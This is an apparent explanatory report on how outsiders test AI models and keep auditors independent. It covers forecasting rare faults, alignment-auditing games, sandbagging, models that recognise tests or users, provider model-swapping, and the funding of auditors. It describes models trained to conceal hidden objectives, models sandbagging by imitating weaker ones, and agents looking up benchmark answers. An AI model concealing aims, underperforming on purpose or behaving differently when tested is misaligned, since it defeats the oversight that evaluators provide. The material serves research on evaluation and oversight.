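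Someone also has to notice the fault when it appears. Suppose a second AI model checks the 300,000 answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A person will then have to read about 300 false alarms along with the three or so real faults, which might take a day or two. A checker that misses half of the real faults is worse, because the tester then needs twice as many trials.

All of this assumes that every conversation is equally likely to go wrong, which is seldom true. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model misbehaves in response to it. One phrasing might work once in 50 tries and another once in a billion, though both would probably fail on a single attempt. For requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 −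 pₙ). If all the probabilities are equal, this is the earlier formula.

The researchers converted each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They drew a line through the ten highest scores in a small test to forecast how bad the worst requests would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, but an ordinary test with 900 failed attempts would have given no forecast.

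Outsiders can copy only part of this method. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, usually read the probabilities directly from the model, but many commercial services don't show these to customers. An outsider could estimate them by sending each request thousands of times, which brings back the expense. The forecasts also depend on the test requests resembling what users will send, and outsiders rarely see users' requests.

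### Looking for faults on purpose

Testers can look for a specific fault directly. Someone who suspects that a chatbot gives bad advice about mixing medicines can ask it only about that topic. She will find out whether the fault exists much sooner than if she waited for it to turn up by chance, but she won't learn how often ordinary users encounter it.

AI models can help people search for faults in generative AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke such faults with and without an AI assistant. On average, 4.0% of each person's attempts succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty people did better with help, six did worse, and 35 found nothing either way. This variation is a good argument for having many testers.

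An AI model can also do the whole search for flaws itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict whether a stroke patient will die or need long-term care. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as underestimating the danger to some group of patients. GPT-6 Astra could only submit patients' details and read the predictions. It took about 16 minutes per model and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts.

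It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed. Most of those described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described things that the researchers could not find in the models. A hospital that acted on every report would waste much of its time. The researchers, who knew what kinds of flaw to expect, also wrote an ordinary computer program for the task, and it found all 24 flaws.

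The task is easier with these models than with a chatbot. Each model takes only 25 pieces of information about a patient and returns a number, so a tester can explore it fairly thoroughly. A chatbot accepts any text, and it may have learned not to reveal what the tester is looking for.

### Hidden aims

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The model had learned to give answers that the programs scoring it during training would rate highly, even when those programs favored oddities such as non-standard naming in Python code. It had also learned to conceal this when asked. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not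 find it.

This result rests on one team's failure, so it doesn't prove that outsiders can't find hidden aims, though people often cite it as proof. The successful teams had access to both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more.

AI agents can play the same game many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with both kinds of inside access found the objective in 13% of attempts. Individual agents tended to fix on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be somewhat inflated.

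A different agent, working without inside access, held hundreds of conversations with each test model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to review many suspicious transcripts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment of this kind, is more encouraging for outsiders. It trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. It then trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

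Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many text fragments, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. The tools for looking inside the models all did worse than this. One of them, meant to make a model more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3% by giving the agent false leads.

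Sheshadri and colleagues didn't let their agent search the training data, which had been so useful in the game with four teams, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The best tool also needs more access than a normal account gives, because the main commercial chatbots usually accept only conversations. So 35.5% is a better guide to what this agent could do as an ordinary customer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

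The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The versions that were hardest to investigate had learned it from examples and then had the stricter training against confessing. On those versions, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which versions are most like a commercial model that has picked up a hidden aim by accident.

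A model can also hide an ability, which testers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at Britain's AISI, studied whether it can be detected. One team trained some models to do worse on tests than they could, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team got most of the models wrong. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like real failures. Examining the models' internals helped a little, but harmless oddities that the first team had planted in the other models caused false alarms.

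Further training worked better. Training on one correct example of a task restored a sandbagging model's full ability at it, even when clever prompts had failed. Sometimes the example improved an honest model too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help design a pathogen may therefore learn more by being allowed to train it than by inspecting its internals.

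*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier case, in which the sabotaging models hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing. At Anthropic, a person working with an auditing agent examined five models and correctly identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. In each of these experiments, the testers were also looking for something that researchers had planted. The tester of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

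### Who the model thinks is asking

One behaviour in *AuditBench* was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Commercial models already do something milder. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks while changing the supposed user's name, email address and job.

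The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people who shared their employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. The tests ran in Claude Code, a programming tool that already puts the user's email address where the model can read it. In one task, Claude chose what to do in a dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really do it. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to possibly harmful requests. Each identity got about 100 items per task.

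On average, the differences were small. With well-known people in AI, compared with members of the public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It also marked answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller with invented people at the same employers.

Some individuals made a much bigger difference. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5.0 points, and it gave real help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often than for the public. It gave such help 13 points less often than for the public when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. These shifts reflect only what the model has learned to associate with a name, and the researchers found no sign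 that anyone had sought special treatment. Two testers with those names could therefore report rates of help 21 points apart for the same model.

The effect also appears in models other than Claude. The researchers ran two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, and Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of them, significantly in 16. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, well-known safety researchers again produced most of the largest shifts, but Askell ranked only 45th, so a tester can't simply avoid a few famous names.

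This is mostly good news for public testers. Zhong and colleagues measured every shift against how a model treated members of the public, so a tester whom the model takes for an ordinary user, such as a parent or a local reporter with a new email address, should get the same answers as other users do. A safety researcher at an AI company may get slightly unusual answers from the model she is responsible for checking, because it doesn't take her for an ordinary user.

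Outsiders can also detect the effect at least as well as insiders can. In the newest GPT and Claude models, under 3% of the reasoning mentioned the user's identity, though the answers still shifted, so a tester who read the reasoning would rarely see that the model had recognised somebody. Sending the same requests from two accounts and comparing the answers is more informative, and anybody can do it. The study is less informative about serious harm, because it mostly measured answers to fixed questions. Claude was also about as likely to refuse well-known people in AI outright as anyone else.

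Testing under an ordinary name doesn't help if the request itself looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real transcript, the chance that a model rated the test as more test-like ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best, so tests are probably getting harder to disguise.

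A model may be able to recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests, and only when asked directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognition and changes in behaviour could diverge substantially in open models. But a tester who sees good behaviour usually can't tell whether the model would have behaved as well outside the test.

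Disguising tests better helps only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a well-informed model could reasonably infer from the task alone that it was being tested. Running a power station would be one such task. Outsiders can avoid much of this problem for everyday questions by reusing real requests. A clinic could test a new chatbot on last month's patient questions, with the names removed.

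Testers with a model's weights can also alter the internal activity linked to recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed the model's behaviour on safety questions, which gives some idea of how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. Outsiders can try this on an open-weight model but not on ChatGPT or Claude.

### Checking that the model is still the same

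A test result is of little use to customers if the model they get isn't the one the tester examined. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a company can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a version with further training, and an unrelated model.

A customer can't detect this by comparing two answers, since most models answer the same question differently each time. But she can compare many. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, a tester sends about 25 prompts to the service, ten times each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. She then lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same word or word fragment. Let A be the average count for two answers from the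 trusted copy, B for two from the service, and C for one of each. The test uses

D = A + B − 2C.

To compare a service with a trusted copy of the model, the tester counts the places where pairs of answers match. She adds the average for two answers from the service to the average for two answers from the trusted copy, then subtracts twice the average for one answer from each. The result, D, is near zero if both sources run the same model, because the three averages are about equal. If answers from the same source match in 12 places on average but answers from different sources match in only 9, D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see how large D gets by chance, the tester repeats the calculation with pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy. If the real D is larger than 95% of those values, she concludes that the service is running something different.

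In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, comparing their answers with those from Meta's published weights. The answers from 11 services didn't match, and each check cost less than a dollar. Chance could explain one or two mismatches if all 31 services were running the published models faithfully, but is unlikely to explain 11. The test can't identify the cause of a mismatch. The companies may have stored the weights at lower precision, added a hidden watermark, or made a mistake in the settings. The result is more than two years old, so it doesn't show whether those services match the published weights today.

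*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) later presented a method that detects providers swapping models for only some requests more reliably than earlier methods did. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) looked at honest services, measuring visible differences between companies that host the same named model, without assuming that they all ran identical weights.

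These tests work much less well when a provider makes legitimate changes, such as making a model's answers more varied, discouraging it from repeating itself, or adding hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* reports that once a tester allows for such changes, both the 2024 method and the rank-based one fail to detect a swap of 10% of the answers in 200 requests. Its own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate changes tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for a general shift and then counts the answers that remain very surprising.

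With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in total, this method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% swap in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. But in one case it never detected a 10% swap to an earlier version of the same model, which may be the swap a provider would be most tempted to make. The paper also compares the company's own method with rival methods, so an independent test would be welcome.

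The method requires the weights of the claimed model, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude is the version that a tester examined. Customers can still compare a chatbot's current answers with its earlier ones, and Gao and colleagues suggest using saved answers in place of the trusted copy. A newspaper could collect 250 answers on the day it tests a chatbot and repeat the same prompts every month. If the answers changed, it would know that its findings might be out of date. A new hidden instruction could change the answers as easily as a new model, though, and only the company can confirm which version it is running. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of this sort between deeper audits.

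### The least access for each question

Bias is probably the best subject for outsiders to test because it often shows up in ordinary answers. A tester can send a chatbot the same CV under two names and compare how often it recommends an interview. If the true rates are 50% and 52%, the usual statistical formula gives a sample of about 9,800 answers for each name for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At a cent per answer, the test would cost about $200.

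Outsiders cannot find out by talking to a chatbot whether a manager overruled a warning before the chatbot was released. They were able to expose OpenAI's agents on the German wiki only because the agents had left traces in public.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What may still escape the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model biased? | A customer's account | Bias that appears only with certain users or in rare situations |
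| Does it give harmful advice? | A customer's account that looks like an ordinary user's | Faults that occur less often than 3/n in n trials |
| Does it have a dangerous capability? | A customer's account, if the model shows the ability; otherwise a version without safety filters and permission to train it | An ability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out |
| Does it have hidden aims? | A customer's account, if the model doesn't conceal them well; otherwise weights and training data | A well-concealed aim, even with full access |
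| Did the company do what it promised? | Internal records and interviews with staff | Deliberate fraud, and records that nobody kept |

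## Who pays the tester and who chooses it

Testers who need a company's records, staff or model weights have to get them from the company, which usually also picks the testers and often pays them. The White House accord keeps this arrangement, since each company hires its own outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do this work, what would make them independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. (She runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules might bring her business.)

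### How honest testers end up giving good news

When a developer chooses its own tester, it can get a flattering report even if every tester is honest. Suppose ten honest firms test chatbots for dangerous advice but draw the line in different places, so that three would call a certain chatbot unsafe and seven would call it acceptable. A firm chosen at random would have a 30% chance of calling it unsafe, but the developer can read the firms' earlier reports and hire one of the seven. Over the years, the three strict firms get less work, until they close or decide that their standards were unreasonable.

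Desai notes that a company can also get a favourable report by agreeing a narrow scope with the tester. If the company asks only whether its chatbot leaks passwords, the report may be entirely accurate, but a hospital will learn nothing from it about the chatbot's medical advice.

Doubtful cases leave room for bias too. Suppose a tester finds 12 dangerous answers in 1,000, five of them debatable, and the developer has promised to stay below 1%. The chatbot fails at 1.2% if she counts all 12, but passes at 0.7% if she leaves out the five. She may sincerely decide to leave them out, especially if the developer has been pleasant to work with and will need a tester again next year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically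 unable to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire and pay an auditor every year to measure what they release. The system already had several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile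 plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, got a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
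3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of these plants. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

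Under the new arrangement, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This is strong evidence that the new arrangement itself caused the improvement.

Plants under the new arrangement also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

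Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

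Every plant in the new arrangement got all its parts, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could collect a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked them, and checks would do less good if a reputation for leniency still won customers. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

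### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results are a good reason to doubt that licensing and rotation will be enough if AI companies keep choosing their auditors. But the researchers could catch false reports because pollution has an agreed measure. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team with the same instruments could check whether a plant met it.

A second tester can check some AI test results by running the same benchmark on the same version of a model, with the same settings, and seeing whether the score is about the same. A judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate, or that a strange remark in a model's reasoning is harmless, can't be checked this way. Paying auditors a bonus for matching a second auditor's judgement might even encourage them to guess what that auditor will say.

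Because there is no agreed measure, a developer that chooses its tester also partly chooses what gets tested. Every auditor in Gujarat measured the same pollutants and filled in the same form. An AI developer that hires pathogen specialists will get tests about pathogens, while one that hires child psychologists will learn how its chatbot treats teenagers. Before anyone can assign testers at random, someone has to decide what they should test, and that person will have much of the power the company had when it chose the tester.

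Auditors may be easier to check in AI than in other industries. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. That would be difficult in a dye factory, but AI researchers already plant hidden behaviours in models to see whether auditors find them. A fund could occasionally give its auditors a model with a known fault and pay a bonus to those who reported it. This would only work if auditors couldn't tell the altered model from the real one, so the fund would probably need the developer's help.

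The number of testers matters too. The experiment had 42 auditing firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and there are only about five leading developers, so even random assignment would soon send an evaluator back to the same company. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, as METR found at OpenAI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated audits, but these would give evaluators and company staff more time to become friends.

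Plants in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could lose their water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten did not submit one in an average year, some because they claimed to be exempt. An AI company that ignores the White House accord risks much less.

### A clearinghouse and a common fund

The day before the companies signed the accord, Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a way to take the choice of auditor away from them. The clearinghouse would work in four steps:

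1. Congress creates the clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of the firms that audit AI.
2. A formal process accredits auditors who meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors.
4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor to it.

The developer would still pay, but an auditor could be strict with it and still get work. The federation, an American policy research group, wants private auditors to do the testing partly because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the same rulings would affect the clearinghouse, because a president who can dismiss most regulators could probably dismiss the officials overseeing it, and could press them to send a lenient auditor to a favoured company. Drawing the auditor's name in public would make that harder.

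Developers could capture the clearinghouse by threatening to leave, since joining is optional. If five of them each paid $4 million a year and one left after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income, and its staff would have that loss in mind during the next audit. Established auditors could also press for accreditation rules that small competitors can't afford to meet, although the federation wants the fees to support newcomers as well. A legal duty to join would address the threat to leave, but not pressure from the president or established auditors.

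Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a simpler fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, so even the smallest contribution would match CAISI's yearly budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay the assessors. It would move assessors to another company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

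With a fixed percentage, a company couldn't cut its payment to punish the fund for a bad report. But somebody would have to decide which spending counts, and a developer that rents its computers might have little capital spending to report. A bigger weakness is that Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Whoever writes a fund's first rules and picks its first managers can influence it for years, so outsiders would need a real say in those decisions from the beginning.

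Pooling the money doesn't secure access either, because developers still control it, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could answer questions slowly and show very little. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It sensibly suggests letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

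### The dispute over evaluators' ties

METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, according to Curi, though OpenAI gave it free use of models for the July investigation. METR's critics worry more about whom its staff know, where they used to work and what they believe.

One of the lead investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

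Other critics object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if evaluators of oil companies had backers like these.

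The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist on such conflicts for each evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. He points to METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, for which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the checklist answer was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

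He also points out that OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator's ties to a competitor could make it too harsh on its client, and ties to the client could make it too lenient.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good argument for hiring former employees, because somebody who has trained a large model will have a better idea of where to look for problems, and an evaluator that turned all such people away might miss a great deal. The argument doesn't extend to owning shares in a developer or discussing jobs with it, since neither makes anyone a better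 tester. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so some of the best-qualified people might have to wait before leading an audit. Banning job talks during an evaluation and for some months afterwards would do the field much less harm.

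The charge of ideological bias is harder to assess. An evaluator who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone may be inclined to read doubtful evidence as a sign of danger. If she also has friends at Anthropic, she may be inclined to trust the company. Readers of her report can't easily tell which of these inclinations, if either, affected her conclusions. *Key Institutional Considerations* says that disclosure and withdrawal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

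Using several evaluators who disagree is probably the best protection. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asked developers to do this and to let the evaluators say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choices but said the terms fell short of Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI also chose all four, so the agreements may not reassure critics who think evaluators share a single outlook.

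The letter would also bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the developer. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is also a large Anthropic customer, so it would probably be barred.

### Pressures from each kind of funder

Every source of funding puts a tester under some pressure, but different sources create different pressures and make the tester likely to overlook different faults.

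| Who pays | What the tester may feel pressure to do | What the tester may neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | Keep donors interested, some of whom may own shares in AI companies | Harms that donors care less about |
| The state | Avoid embarrassing ministers or favoured companies | The government's own use of AI |
| The company under test | Win the next contract | Anything outside the agreed scope |
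| Developers through a common fund | Keep the industry as a whole content | Faults that all developers share |
| Customers or insurers | Produce results that help them buy or set prices | Harm to people who aren't customers |

Philanthropists have paid for a lot of evaluation so far, and a donor normally has less to gain from a favorable report than the company being tested. Koivula and Tlaie think donations are too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A state can pay more, but it can also stop its testers from publishing, as the US government reportedly did with CAISI.

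A credit rating agency paid by investors is a useful comparison for a tester paid by customers, since both investors and customers want to know about faults before they buy. But a hospital would pay to learn whether a chatbot gets doses wrong, and probably not to learn whether it would help someone attack a different hospital. Anyone can read a published result without paying, so a tester that depends on customers also has a reason to keep its best findings for subscribers.

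Insurers have a wider interest, because they pay for accidents whoever causes them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to developers that have undergone credible outside assessment. They acknowledge that insuring AI is harder than insuring cars, since a single AI failure could affect people worldwide at once. It would also require clear liability laws, because a developer that expects never to pay for damage has little reason to buy insurance.

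## What a public testing infrastructure would need

A tester with secure funding and no ties to the developers still needs software, unpublished test questions, computers, and models that stay the same long enough to study. Some of these are already free to anyone, but others depend on what the developers choose to provide.

### Testing software

Software is the most developed part. AISI released its toolkit, Inspect, for free in 2024. A tester can use it to describe a task, run almost any model on that task many times, mark the answers and log every step. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests, so a newspaper could try a new model on public science questions without writing its own. METR built its own platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research replaced its in-house system with Inspect after a three-month trial.

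Tests of agents need more than a toolkit, because an agent that can run programs may damage the tester's own computers or get out onto the internet. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that describes its whole set-up in five layers:

1. Evaluate: the software that runs and scores the tests.
2. Isolate: sealed environments, with stronger seals for more dangerous work.
3. Connect: a gateway to the companies' models that records requests and controls spending.
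4. Run: the researchers' own machines, data and computing power.
5. Scale: supercomputers for hosting the largest open-weight models.

The playbook came out about five weeks before AISI's agents targeted strangers on the live internet. A laboratory that uses the playbook should therefore also adopt the security changes that AISI described in October.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced another free system, HAL, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours by running agents on hundreds of rented machines at once. Setting up a single benchmark could previously take one person a week. HAL also records everything the agents do. The researchers searched these logs with an AI model's help and found agents that had used the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found a leak of test data in one of the agent programs and had to throw out its results,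 after already spending a significant sum on running it.

The main thing missing is people with time to read the logs. AISI has released two free tools to help read them, Inspect Scout and Transect, but a person still has to decide whether a strange step was a mistake, a trick or a fault in the test.

### Secret test questions

Kapoor and colleagues also caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. A tester can prevent this by keeping the questions private, as CAISI, METR and SecureBio do with some of theirs. But if the model runs on a company's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the company could keep a copy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when METR tests an open-weight model on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that agree to retain no data. For a closed model, the developer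 itself has to make that promise, and outsiders can't easily check whether the developer keeps it.

Private questions also become too easy as models improve. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt many of its tasks so it can compare a model's success with the time a person needs. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set had too few hard tasks. Adding harder tasks is slow because somebody has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

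Testers now mostly keep their own questions secret, so readers have to trust that the questions are good. A shared organization could improve on this by holding tests deposited by university groups and publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would run the tests on every new model and publish the scores. Each year it might retire a fifth of the questions and publish them so that critics could see whether they had been fair.

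NIST's new programme for grading models on private data comes closest to this, but NIST also houses the American centre that stopped publishing. An organisation holding the data would be harder for any one government to silence if universities in several countries governed it.

### Computing power and the insides of models

The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most university departments own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much academic research, has been building a shared supply of computing power called the National AI Research Resource. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 projects since 2024. In September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to run the permanent version (SDSC, 2026). NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

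Both programmes serve science in general. A team testing a newly released model cannot wait a few months for its turn, as a team studying proteins usually can. Reserving a small share of the machines for urgent testing would make them far more useful to testers and take little capacity from other researchers.

Another public project, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), already lets researchers look inside large models. Northeastern University set it up with a $9 million grant from NSF. A researcher sends instructions over the internet, and NDIF runs them on a shared copy of a model, so she can read or change the model's calculations at any step without needing her own machines. NDIF covers only open models. Those listed in its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama 3.1 405B, which is far too big for an ordinary laboratory's computers.

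A developer could offer the same kind of service for a closed model without handing over the weights. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest giving testers special research connections or letting them work on the company's own servers. Suppose a university wants to know whether a chatbot internally recognises 1,000 test questions as tests. It sends the company a short program, which the company runs on the computers that hold the weights, and gets back 1,000 numbers. The company has to check that the program doesn't leak the weights a little at a time. The university needs proof that the program ran on the real model and that nobody kept its questions. Some chips can help with this by issuing a signed record of what they ran.

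OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for working on data without copying it, has run trials of such arrangements. Testers still have no regular service they can use without negotiating a separate contract with each company.

### Dated and retired versions

A result is much more useful if other people can test the same model later. Developers often sell dated versions, which stay available for a while after a newer one comes out. But Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swapped the weights behind a model name without notice. An OpenAI update also removed a setting from two models and broke several agent programs the researchers were testing.

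Developers eventually withdraw old versions of their models altogether. If a hospital used a chatbot in 2025 and a patient sues in 2028, an expert may be unable to ask that chatbot the patient's question again. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't oblige it to let outsiders use them.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. But running it is expensive, because it ties up chips that could serve paying customers. A developer could keep retired versions switched off and start one for a week when several testers had booked it.

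### A public store of results

Testers often pay for work that others have already done. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist who each run much the same tests on the same models. Most of them then publish a single score without the models' individual answers, which the others could have used.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, runs a shared store of test results called Every Eval Ever. It provides a standard format for results, along with tools that convert logs from Inspect and other programs. By April 2026 it held results from dozens of contributors. Kapoor and colleagues have also published all their logs. If an auditor finds that a university ran the right test last week, she can spend her money on a different test, or rerun a tenth of the university's test to check its results.

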